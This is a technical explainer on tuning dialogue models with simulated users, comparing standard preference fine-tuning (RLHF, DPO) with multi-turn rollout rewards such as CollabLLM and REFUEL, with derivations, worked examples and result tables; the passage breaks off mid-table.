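# Tuning Dialogue Models Against Simulated Users: Reward Estimates, Their Errors, and the Comparison with Standard Preference Fine-Tuning

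## What does standard preference-based fine-tuning optimise, and what does it miss in a conversation?

Tuning a dialogue model against simulated users means training a chatbot in conversation with a second model that plays the user. The model in training (the assistant) replies, the second model (the user simulator) responds as a user might, and the conversation continues for a few more turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it. A scorer, often another language model applying written criteria, then rates the whole conversation, and training makes the replies that led to good conversations more likely. Standard preference-based fine-tuning, the older and more common approach, compares single replies to a fixed conversation history without continuing the conversation. Both approaches aim to produce an assistant that people find useful, but they can favour different replies.

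A user might ask for help with a personal statement for an application without saying whether it is for, say, a nursing degree or a scholarship. The assistant can guess and draft five hundred words at once, or it can first ask what the statement is for. Asking seems less helpful at that moment because it delays the draft. But two turns later, a scholarship applicant who received a nursing-school draft may still be explaining what to take out, while one who was asked the question may already have a draft that fits.

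### From comparisons to a reward

Preference-based fine-tuning starts from pairs of replies to the same prompt, in which a person, or more recently a model, has marked one reply as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

Training then needs a link between the quality nobody can see and the choices everybody can. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, count among the foundations of user simulation as well. It assumes that each reply y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a single number, and that the chance of a labeller preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

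P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, a labeller has a 50% chance of preferring either one. The chance of preferring the higher-reward response is 73% with a reward gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. So if 73 labellers in 100 prefer the immediate draft to the question, the draft's reward is 1 higher.

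The classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to these pairs. This is a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number instead of words. Fitting it means minimising −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) over the data, where y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one, so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. The assistant then generates replies of its own, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes up the following quantity:

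average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the assistant in training and π₀ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the assistant from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to that in its training pairs, and without the penalty the assistant tends to produce only a few high-scoring answers.

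Their own contribution, direct preference optimisation (DPO), removes the separate reward model. For any reward r, the model that maximises the penalised score has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This is the reference model with each reply's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one, and it is far too expensive to compute, because it runs over every possible reply. But the same formula, solved for the reward, reads

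r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

and Z depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two replies to one prompt, so Z drops out. What remains is a loss in terms of the assistant itself, averaged over the pairs:

L = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

In this formula, π(y|x) is the probability the assistant assigns to the whole reply y after prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the assistant's implied reward ranks the rejected reply above the preferred one. Without this weighting, training could severely degrade the model's output.

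DPO is still used. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes it in similar terms, and the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports using over 100,000 pairs, one pass through the data, and β = 0.1. At that β, an implied reward gap of 1 means that the odds of the preferred reply against the rejected one have risen by a factor of about 22,000. In long replies, this takes only a small change in the probability of each token (word fragment). If each reply has 250 tokens, every token of the preferred reply need only become about 2% more likely, and every token of the rejected one about 2% less likely.

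The disappearance of Z limits what preference comparisons can reveal about a conversation. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model. This is harmless for isolated questions. In a conversation, though, the prompt is everything said so far, including the assistant's own earlier replies. A history in which the user has explained what the statement is for is better than one in which the user is complaining about a draft. This difference is between histories, so comparing two replies to the same history cannot reveal it.

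### How a conversation becomes a set of single replies

Most preference methods treat every task as a single exchange. In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) find this in all the work from Christiano and colleagues (2017), through Ziegler and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues (2022), to DPO. To apply such a method to a multi-turn conversation, developers usually treat everything before the last reply as one long prompt and train only that reply. Rafailov and colleagues did this with Anthropic's collection of human–assistant dialogues.

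Newer recipes split the conversation log differently but still compare replies only as responses to a fixed history. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on an open model for Italian and English, describes making one training sample for each assistant message, with the full history up to that point. Two versions of the Qwen3 model, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, then write the competing replies. This gives every reply position some training, including the early ones.

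*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, explains that the conversations in its multi-turn pairs differ only in the last turn because otherwise it would be unclear which turn made one better. This precaution is sensible, but it rules out any pair in which an early question leads to a better ending. Multi-turn pairs account for 10,000 of the 259,922 prompts. In half of them, a model extends an original prompt with follow-up requests. In the other half, the earlier user messages are related questions or paraphrases generated independently of one another, so a clarifying question would never get an answer.

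In these multi-turn pairs, the preferred final reply comes from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. The stronger model's reply is assumed to be better, and no one compares the two. If both models respond to the personal-statement request with a draft, the pair contains no information about asking the user questions, only about drafting.

Human-labelled data follows the same pattern. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, released 40,476 comparisons, with an average of 3.5 turns of context and three to five annotators for each. The user messages came from real conversations with ChatGPT. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers had other models rewrite the assistant's earlier replies, and the annotators judged only the final reply. A user's second message in this data therefore responds to a ChatGPT reply that has since been replaced.

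In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) tested how much multi-turn data of this sort helps. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with DPO on single-turn pairs, then used GPT-4.1 to compare its answers at the end of a conversation with its answers to the same requests without the earlier turns. The in-conversation answers won 35.0% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean the model lost nothing in conversation. Adding 20,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations to the preference data raised the figure to 44.2%, with no loss on a single-turn chat benchmark. The gain is useful, but the test's user turns are model-written requests that each stand alone, and GPT-4 supplied the earlier assistant replies. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the tuned model continues a conversation that contains its own replies.

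### Histories the assistant did not write

In deployment, each of the model's replies becomes part of the history for its next one, so the histories depend on how the model itself tends to reply. The training histories depend instead on how the model or person that produced the log tended to reply. This difference is history mismatch. Gao and colleagues use the statistical term, covariate shift, and liken it to a familiar problem in imitation learning, for which Ross and colleagues worked out a mathematical bound in 2011. For example, a system that learns to drive by copying a careful driver sees few examples of getting back onto the road from the verge.

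Suppose the logs behind the personal-statement training came from a model that usually asked about the purpose first. The trained assistant then learns to write a good draft after the user has said "it's for a nursing degree". If it drafts at once when deployed, it will keep ending up in conversations where the draft is wrong and the user is irritated. It has had little practice at repairing these, so it may handle them badly even if its error on the stored conversations is low.

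More logs of the same kind do not solve the problem, because they contain another system's mistakes. The direct solution is to train on conversations that the current assistant has just taken part in, as Gao and colleagues' method REFUEL does. This requires a person or a simulator to supply the user's side.

### A reward that stops at the reply

Even with perfectly matched histories, the score for a reply would cover only that reply, not its effect on later turns. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why assistants so rarely ask clarifying questions. An annotator who sees only the next message has trouble judging the value of a question, and may favour a complete answer that assumes too much over a question that leaves the task unfinished.

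This does not follow from the formulas, since Bradley–Terry fits whatever labellers prefer. A labeller who imagined the next few messages could mark the question as better, but they would have to guess both how the user would respond and what the assistant would do with the response. Standard labelling doesn't help with either guess.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether preference labels based on a later outcome work better than single-turn labels. They used factual search questions, many of them ambiguous, and generated six candidate clarifying questions for each. One set of labels came from an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons. For the other set, a trained user simulator answered each clarifying question, the system gave its final answer, and the label depended on whether that answer matched the one the simulated user wanted. GPT-4 played the user in the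 final test, which scored answers against those of human annotators on a scale of 0 to 100. With Llama 3 as the base model, the score was 31.5 before preference training, 30.9 after training on the single-turn labels, and 36.5 after training on the outcome labels. With Llama 2, the single-turn labels raised the score from 25.9 to 28.3, but the outcome labels raised it more, to 32.8.

The comparison somewhat favours the outcome labels, because they drew on the correct answers, which the reward model had no access to. Every pair here compared two clarifying questions, so the figures concern which question to ask, not whether to ask one. They support the narrower claim that a single-turn reward model is a poor guide to which questions will turn out useful.

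### The conversation as a decision process

Both gaps are easier to state in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, which treats a conversation as a series of decisions. In Gao and colleagues' formulation, the state s is the whole history up to and including the user's latest message, and the action a is the assistant's reply. The next state is the history with that reply and the user's next message added. The whole conversation receives a score after the last turn. Standard preference-based fine-tuning is the special case in which the conversation ends after one action.

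*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the user in this picture as the transition function, which determines what comes next. It adds that the user's intent is hidden from the assistant, which sees only the messages. Real users rarely spell out their goal at the start. In the personal-statement case, the hidden part is the purpose of the application, and the assistant can find it out by asking. Conversations usually involve few decisions. In WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, 91% of conversations fit within five turns.

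The quantity that single-reply training leaves out is the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = the expected final score of the conversation, given that the assistant gives reply a after history s and then carries on in its usual way

Judging replies without seeing the rest of the conversation can reverse a preference, as an invented example shows. Suppose half the users who ask for help with a personal statement want it for nursing and half for a scholarship. An immediate draft guesses right half the time. A right guess leads to a final score of 8 and a wrong one, after repairs, to 4, so the draft's Q-value is 6. Asking first always leads to a score of 8, minus half a point for the extra turn, so its Q-value is 7.5. A labeller who sees only the two replies might give the draft 6 and the question 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those scores imply a 95% probability of preferring the draft, although it leads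 to a worse conversation on average.

The Q-value of asking a question depends on what the user has already said. If the user has already mentioned the nursing degree, drafting has a Q-value of 8 and asking has 7.5. For a similar reason, *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), a study of training assistants to draw information out of users, gives each question two separate rewards. One measures the new information the question elicits immediately, and the other estimates what the conversation can still achieve afterwards. A score at the end of the conversation would not by itself show which questions were good and which were bad.

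Under the definition, a reply's value also depends on how the user behaves. Suppose some users ignore the question and repeat their request. With these users, the assistant uses up a turn and still has to guess, which is worth 5.5, less than drafting at once. With these numbers, asking is the better reply only if more than a quarter of users answer the question, and whether they do cannot be determined from the text of either reply.

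A stored log cannot settle it either, because it contains only the continuation that followed the reply the logged system gave. Trying the other reply is easy on the assistant's side because, as Gao and colleagues note, one only has to feed the partial conversation back into the model. But the original user cannot respond to the draft, forget it, and then respond to the question.

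## How do simulated future turns become a reward for the present reply?

Because nothing carries over between runs, a simulated user can respond to the draft, then start again from the same stored history and respond to the question. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) uses this for training. It continues the conversation several times after each candidate reply, scores the results, and uses the average score as the reward for that reply.

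### Playing each reply forward

The procedure starts from a conversation history that ends with a user's message, to which the assistant writes two or more candidate replies. After each candidate, a language model prompted to act as the user writes the next message, the assistant answers it, and the exchange continues for up to w further turns, where w is called the window. Both models' outputs are partly random, so Wu and colleagues run several such continuations, or rollouts, for each candidate.

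The simulator has a goal that the assistant cannot see. In the writing task, the goal is a finished document, which the researchers put into the simulator's prompt and tell it not to copy from. They also tell the simulator to start with vague requests, mention preferences, and make occasional mistakes, such as typing "climate chnge". Before each message, the simulator writes a private note on how the assistant's current solution differs from the goal. It ends the conversation when it judges that the goal has been met or that the assistant cannot help further. All of this behavior comes from the prompt, and the simulator is not trained on real users' messages.

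The resulting quantity is the multiturn-aware reward:

MR(a | s, g) = the average of R*(s, a, f | g) over the simulated continuations f

Here s is the history, a is the candidate reply, g is the user's hidden goal, and f is a continuation of up to w turns. The conversation-level reward R* is a single score for the whole conversation up to the end of the window. MR therefore estimates the reply's Q-value, ignoring anything after w turns.

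The Q-value also assumes that the assistant "carries on in its usual way". This is true when the model being trained writes the later replies itself, but Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write the assistant's side of their stored training data. Those rewards therefore measure how well a reply works out when GPT-4o continues the conversation. The much smaller model trained on them may handle the later turns less well.

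Wu and colleagues describe MR as a causal estimate. The rollouts share a history and differ in the candidate reply, so a consistent difference in their scores comes from the reply. By contrast, in a collection of finished conversations, clarifying questions might be correlated with good endings only because patient users both answer questions and finish their tasks. The causal claim applies to the simulated user, and extends to people only as far as they would have reacted the same way.

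The goal g stays fixed across all rollouts from one history, so a lucky guess earns a high reward. If the hidden goal is a nursing application and the assistant drafts a nursing statement without asking, every rollout can go well. The training data reflects the risk of guessing only if it includes other conversations that begin similarly but have different goals.

### What the score contains

The conversation-level reward has three parts:

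R* = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's rating

The first part of the reward, task success, is measured by comparing the solution in the conversation with a reference. For a maths problem, this means checking the final answer. For a document, it means computing BLEU, a measure of how many words and short phrases two texts share. The second part is a penalty of λ for each token the user has to read or write, capped at 1 in total. The third is a rating between 0 and 1 from a language model that judges how engaging the assistant was.

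Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for coding and maths. The penalty for a thousand tokens is therefore 0.1 in a writing conversation and 0.5 in a maths conversation. Documents vary greatly in length, and many would have reached the cap at the higher rate. At 0.0005, the penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens, so a maths conversation of 3,400 tokens receives the same penalty as one of 2,000.

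Developers can change how much each part of the reward counts. In verl's *Recipe* (2025), an open-source version that Shirley Wu helped to run, the default weights are 1 for accuracy, 1 for interactivity and −0.0001 for each token, so 10,000 tokens offset the reward for one correct answer.

In the personal-statement case, suppose the hidden goal is a scholarship application and the immediate draft assumes a nursing degree. A judge who sees only the replies rates the draft 0.8 and the question 0.5, so a single-reply comparison favours the draft. Three invented rollouts for each reply give a different result:

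| Reply | Judge's rating of the reply alone | Rollout scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate draft | 0.8 | 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Clarifying question | 0.5 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.7 |

In the rollout that scores 0.9, the simulated user points out the wrong purpose at once and the assistant rewrites the statement. In the one that scores 0.2, the user says only that the draft "doesn't sound right", and the assistant polishes a nursing statement for two turns. The 0.2 might be a BLEU of 0.2, minus a penalty of 0.3 for 3,000 tokens, plus a rating of 0.3. The first rollout after the question might score 0.7, from a BLEU of 0.3, minus a penalty of 0.2 for 2,000 tokens, plus a rating of 0.6.

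The question scores higher on average, but the best single rollout follows the draft. With only one rollout per reply, the draft could easily have scored higher. Using three rollouts reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

In an example from Wu and colleagues' coding task, a simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python library. One reply immediately gives code that also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. The other reply asks which tokenizer to use and how to handle errors, and checks that the punctuation can stay. The code scores higher with a judge of immediate helpfulness. Both replies score zero on task success alone, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. MR is clearly higher for the question, especially with windows of two or three turns, by which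 time the user's answers have led to a function that passes every test.

Under MR, the same question can earn a high reward in one conversation and a low one in another. Wu and Galley (2025), in *Building the Future of Collaborative AI*, point out that repeated questions are inefficient in most tasks because the user's goal remains unmet, but in a game of twenty questions the player makes progress by asking.

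### The cost of one comparison

The main experiments used a window of two turns and three rollouts per reply. Comparing two replies therefore requires generating 12 simulated user messages (2 replies × 3 rollouts × 2 turns) and 12 assistant replies, then scoring the six resulting conversations. Standard labelling requires one judgement on two existing replies.

Wu and colleagues' stored training sets contain 500 conversations for each of three tasks, with 7,457 turns in total. With one pair of replies per turn and no conversation ending early, the rollouts would require about 179,000 generated messages. This number rises in proportion to the number of candidates, the number of rollouts and the length of the window. The stored conversations average about five turns, so simulating one to its end from the first reply would take four further turns instead of two, doubling the messages needed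 for that comparison.

Credit can also be assigned without separate rollouts from each turn. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, put the extra sampling for rollout-based rewards at eight to ten times. They instead train a second model to predict the final score of whole conversations, and use its predictions to determine how much each turn contributed. In one version, the turns' shares add up to the final score. The drawback is that the credit depends on which kinds of turn tend to appear in successful conversations, since the method never tries a different reply at the same point to see what would have happened.

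### Results with simulated users

Wu and colleagues tested their method on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. GPT-4o-mini played the user in three tasks: writing an article, solving a programming problem, and solving a difficult maths problem. The tests used 100 articles from the website Medium, 600 programming problems and 200 maths problems.

The researchers compared four tuned versions of the model with two baselines, the untuned model and the same model with a long prompt telling it to ask clarifying questions and offer suggestions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring replies, while PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and DPO use the rewards to adjust the model's preferences among replies. Offline DPO used the stored conversations, and online DPO continued with new ones that the model took part in.

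| Task and measure | Untuned | Prompted | SFT | PPO | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 35.2 | 38.5 | 36.4 | 36.8 |
| Writing: thousands of tokens | 2.49 | 2.18 | 2.21 | 2.00 | 2.15 | 2.00 |
| Writing: interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 68.0 | 78.0 | 82.0 | 92.0 |
| Coding: % of solutions passing | 9.3 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 14.0 | 12.3 | 13.0 |
| Coding: thousands of tokens | 1.59 | 1.51 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.31 |
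| Coding: interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 42.0 | 40.7 | 46.7 | 52.0 |
| Maths: % correct | 11.0 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 16.5 |
| Maths: thousands of tokens | 3.40 | 2.90 | 2.88 | 2.59 | 2.40 | 2.37 |
| Maths: interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 52.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |

Wu and colleagues report that online DPO achieved average relative gains over the best baselines of 18.5% in task performance, 13.3% in efficiency and 46.3% in interactivity. The largest gain in task performance, 32% in maths, is a rise from 12.5% to 16.5% correct, or eight more problems out of 200. In coding, the 18% gain is 12 more problems out of 600. In writing, the prompt alone accounts for more than half of the improvement in BLEU from the untuned model to online DPO. The interactivity average is slightly too high because its maths component uses the untuned model's 44.0 as the baseline instead of the prompted model's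 46.0.

Interactivity improved most, and it was also part of the training reward. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged it with a rubric that gives the top rating to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", so a model rewarded for asking questions will score well. With the average scores from the writing task, the reward formula gives about 0.53 for the untuned model and 1.09 for the model trained with online DPO. The interactivity rating accounts for 83% of that difference and BLEU for 8%.

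All the tuned versions in the table learned from multiturn-aware rewards, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of looking ahead. Wu and colleagues tested that effect on the writing task with an ablation, an experiment that changes one component at a time. They trained with windows of one, two and three turns, and with three rewards that use no turns after the reply: a judge's helpfulness rating, BLEU alone, and the full formula with w = 0.

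In the *CollabLLM* ablation, rewards that included future turns generally did better, and Wu and colleagues chose w = 2 as the best balance of quality and computation. BLEU scores varied little across the rewards, from about 36.5 to 37.3. Interactivity varied more, from 0.54 to 0.70, as did length, from about 1,840 to 2,190 tokens. Including future turns in the reward therefore changed how the assistant conducted the conversation much more than it changed the finished document, at least as measured by BLEU.

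The maths results also come from a weak starting point. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the offline DPO version with the newer Gemma-3-4B-IT, and maths accuracy was 82.3% both before and after tuning.

### Asking when there is nothing to clarify

A model trained to ask questions may ask too many. To see whether the habit carried over to a new task, Wu and colleagues took the model trained on coding conversations and tested it on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories, some of which are ambiguous. In one story, a child visits the zoo with grandparents, and the question "Where did they go when they left?" could refer to leaving the zoo or leaving the child. The model should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous and answer when it is clear.

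| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Answered when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned with MR | 52.8% | 72.3% |

The habit of asking for clarification did transfer. The tuned model asked about more than half of the ambiguous questions, over three times as many as before. But its accuracy on clear questions fell from 90.4% to 72.3%, so the share on which it asked for unnecessary clarification rose from 9.6% to 27.7%. Wu and colleagues describe accuracy on clear questions as remaining high, which overstates the result.

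If both kinds of mistake matter equally, this trade is worthwhile only when at least a third of questions are ambiguous. Below that, the tuned model makes more mistakes than the untuned one.

### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the untuned model, the prompted model or the tuned one. Participants made notes on their topic and then had at least eight exchanges with the assistant. They rated the interaction after every three exchanges and the document at the end, both on a scale from 1 to 10.

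The study's two main results are a 17.6% increase in satisfaction and a 10.4% reduction in time. The satisfaction figure matches a gap of 17.6 percentage points in the share of participants who rated their document 9 or 10, which was 56.9% with the tuned model and 39.3% with the untuned one. With between 60 and 70 people per assistant, the 95% margin of error on that gap is about 17 points, nearly as large as the gap. The shares who rated their document 8 or above were much closer, at 91.4% and 88.5%.

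The tuned model's average ratings were slightly higher than those of the stronger of the two baselines. Microsoft's *CollabLLM* announcement reports a lead of 0.12 points for the document and 0.14 for the interaction, with 129 seconds less time spent. The prompted model, which also asked many questions, was the slowest of the three, and participants took 15.6% less time with the tuned model than with the prompted one. One participant complained that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over", but another had to repeat information to the tuned model too.

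This is better evidence than the simulated tests because real people wrote the messages and gave the ratings. However, participants were told to make a genuine effort with the assistant, for example by answering its questions. The value of a clarifying question depends on how many users answer it, and these instructions made that number artificially high. An assistant that asks many questions might do worse with people in a hurry.

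The study also did not include an assistant tuned on the same writing tasks with single-reply rewards. Microsoft's announcement calls the untuned model "a baseline trained with single-turn rewards", but this describes its original, general-purpose training. The tuned model had extra practice at helping people write documents, which may explain some of its advantage. The study cannot separate the effect of this practice from the effect of simulating future turns.

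### Labelling a question by the answers it leads to

*CollabLLM* needs a judge and a token penalty because there are many ways to help someone write an article. For factual questions, Zhang and colleagues can use simpler outcome labels that depend only on whether the final answer is the one the user wanted.

Zhang and colleagues' method also accounts for differences between users. When asked who the highest-paid football player is, GPT-4 named Cristiano Ronaldo and other soccer players, while Gemini named the American quarterback Joe Burrow. Each reply satisfies only some of the people who might ask. Zhang and colleagues took search questions for which several annotators had recorded an answer, and treated each distinct answer as a separate simulated user. They ran the exchange once for each user and scored a clarifying question by the share of users who ended up with exactly the answer they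 wanted.

A direct answer is scored the same way, except that every user gets the same answer. With one soccer fan and one American football fan, naming Ronaldo scores 0.5, while asking which sport the user means scores 1 if the system then answers both correctly. If both users wanted the soccer player, asking and answering directly would each score 1, and the label would go to the direct answer because ties count against asking. This tie rule is the only penalty for the extra turn, so a question that helps one user in ten still beats a direct answer that satisfies the other nine, even though those nine must now respond to the question.

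If a reply is scored against one simulated user with a single hidden goal, it can earn a high reward by guessing that goal by luck. Averaging the reward over users with different goals avoids this, but requires data with several valid answers to the same request. Such data is available for search questions but rare for essays or code.

One simulator produced the labels and another, GPT-4, ran the final test, which kept costs down and reduced the risk that the system would learn one simulator's habits. The test used 1,960 questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 answers each. The system received no credit for a user if GPT-4 could find no sensible response to the clarifying question, or if GPT-4's response contained the wanted answer.

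The gains already described for the two Llama models also appeared with Gemma, a 7-billion-parameter model from Google. Its score was 28.8 before preference training, 29.5 after training on single-turn labels and 33.9 after training on outcome labels. But the outcome labels helped about as much on the unambiguous questions as on the ambiguous ones:

| Base model | Ambiguous: before → after | Unambiguous: before → after |
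|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.6 → 28.2 | 31.0 → 38.3 |
| Llama 3 | 26.5 → 31.7 | 37.6 → 42.9 |
| Gemma | 23.6 → 28.6 | 35.7 → 40.7 |

An unambiguous question has only one accepted answer, so finding out what the user means cannot explain the improvement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model recover correct answers in general, but some of their examples suggest that the simulated user gives hints. When asked how many islands the Federated States of Micronesia includes, the system replied, "Which specific islands are you referring to?" The simulated user, who knew the wanted answer, said it meant all the "islands and islets" of the country. The system then gave the reference answer, "607 islands and islet", while the model that answered directly had said 600. The filter for leaked answers removes only responses that contain the whole answer, so it misses hints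 like this one. A real user would not know the answer and so could not give the hint.

These scores come from systems that ask a question every time. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to choose between asking and answering. With Llama 2, outcome labels raised the share of requests where the model asked a clarifying question from 12% to 56%, and the score from 21.3 to 24.3. The system that always asked scored 32.8, partly because the score includes no penalty for the extra turn.

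Training only slightly improved the model's choice of when to ask a clarifying question. A system that asked equally often but at random scored 23.4, less than one point below the trained model. The trained model's choices matched human labels of ambiguity in 53.7% of cases, against 52.1% for random choices. It was better at recognising when a direct answer would be sufficient and correct, with 61.9% accuracy against 55.4%. This is consistent with the training labels, which record whether a clarifying question improved the final answer. Clarifying a question that a person finds ambiguous may not be worthwhile if the system would get the answer wrong anyway.

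The value of a question therefore depends on the system that uses the reply to it. In the main experiments, one model asked the clarifying question and a separate model gave the final answer. When Zhang and colleagues used a single model for both, as in an ordinary assistant, the score fell from 36.5 to 34.6 with Llama 3 and from 32.8 to 28.7 with Llama 2.

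## How is the model updated from these rewards?

### Keeping only the ranking

The simplest way to train on reward estimates is to use only their order. *CollabLLM* builds a DPO pair at each turn of a simulated conversation, with the higher-scoring candidate reply as the preferred one. It then adds the first exchange from that reply's rollout to the history, the assistant writes new candidates, and the process repeats until the conversation ends. DPO needs no change because its loss can be computed on any labelled pair, whether the label comes from a person or a simulation.

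Offline DPO does this once, on stored pairs. In online DPO, the current model writes both the candidates and the assistant's side of the rollouts, so the histories and the estimates stay current as the model changes. Online DPO did better on all nine measures in *CollabLLM*'s simulated tests, but it also trained for longer, so fresh data may not explain the whole gain.

DPO loses information by ignoring the size of the gap between two replies' reward estimates, treating a gap of 0.01 exactly like a gap of 0.5. In *CollabLLM*'s stored coding data, preferred replies had an average estimate of 0.49 and rejected ones 0.21. In the writing data the averages were much closer, at 0.31 and 0.25. DPO also has no natural stopping point when a pair always carries the same label, because the loss keeps falling as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

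### Fitting the size of the difference

REFUEL, the method of Gao and colleagues, uses the difference between two scores as a target. It aims to raise the Q-values of the assistant's replies without moving far from the current model π_t:

average of Q(s, y) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t)

A larger η allows a larger change. The best next model has the same form as in DPO, with the Q-value in place of the reward and the current model in place of the frozen reference:

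π_next(y|s) = π_t(y|s) · e^(η Q(s, y)) / Z(s)

Solving for the Q-value gives

Q(s, y) = (1/η) · ( ln[ π_next(y|s) / π_t(y|s) ] + ln Z(s) )

As in DPO, Z(s) depends only on the history, so subtracting the equation for a second reply y′ removes it:

Q(s, y) − Q(s, y′) = (1/η) · ( ln[ π_next(y|s) / π_t(y|s) ] − ln[ π_next(y′|s) / π_t(y′|s) ] )

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that the models can compute. The left-hand side is unknown, but simulation can estimate it. The current model and the simulated user continue the conversation once after y and once after y′, and a scorer rates the two finished conversations R and R′. By definition, the average of R over all possible continuations is Q(s, y), so R − R′ is an unbiased estimate of the difference in Q-values. It is a noisy one, but a least-squares fit can use noisy targets, because the prediction with the smallest average squared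 error is the targets' average. The loss is therefore

L = ( (1/η) · ( ln[ π(y|s) / π_t(y|s) ] − ln[ π(y′|s) / π_t(y′|s) ] ) − (R − R′) )²

Suppose the clarifying question leads to a score of 0.7 and the immediate draft to 0.5, with η = 5. The target for the difference in log-ratios is 5 × 0.2 = 1. Before the update, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The loss reaches zero when the odds of the question against the draft have risen 2.7-fold. If the model chose the question over the draft 10% of the time before the update, it would then do so 23% of the time. Raising the odds further would increase the loss again.

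A single pair of rollouts can favour the worse reply. In the earlier invented example, pairing the draft's best rollout (0.9) with the question's rollout that scored 0.7 gives a target of −1, which favours the draft, but the average over all nine possible pairings is +1, which favours the question. REFUEL runs only one rollout per reply, so these errors have to average out across similar histories elsewhere in the data.

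Averaging scores can also lead to a different choice from counting wins. Suppose conversations that follow the draft score 0.8 two times out of three and 0.1 the third time, while those that follow the question always score 0.7. If single rollouts decided the labels, DPO would train the model towards the draft, because it wins two times out of three. REFUEL would train the model towards the question, because the draft's average is 0.57.

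To collect the data, Gao and colleagues pick a conversation length of one to five turns and a random turn within it. The current model holds the whole conversation with the simulated user, then goes back to the chosen turn, writes a different reply, and continues to the same length. This removes the history mismatch, because the model itself produced the history. REFUEL's two rollouts share a history and differ in the reply, which is the same comparison that *CollabLLM* relies on for its own causal claim. An appendix to *CollabLLM* therefore wrongly groups REFUEL with methods that learn only correlations from finished conversations.

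Gao and colleagues also prove that, if the fit is good on average, some model produced during training performs nearly as well as any comparison model whose conversations the trained models also produce reasonably often. This last condition matters for clarifying questions because a model that almost never asks one will rarely generate a pair that contains one, so it has few chances to learn that asking increases the reward.

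### REFUEL's gains come late in the conversation

Gao and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B on reasoning problems from the UltraInteract dataset. They prompted Llama-3.1-70B to pretend to be the user and think of the next question. Unlike *CollabLLM*'s simulator, this simulated user had no hidden goal. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, scored the conversations during training. For the test, GPT-4 compared each tuned model's conversations with the untuned model's on 500 prompts.

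The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won, by turn. REBEL is an earlier single-turn method by some of the same researchers. It uses the same least-squares loss, so the REBEL models differ from REFUEL mainly in their training data. In every row except the first, the model being tuned wrote the replies being compared.

| Method and training data | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
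|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO: stored histories and replies, last turn | 51.2 | 46.8 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| DPO: stored histories, last turn | 56.2 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| DPO: stored histories, rollouts from any turn | 57.4 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
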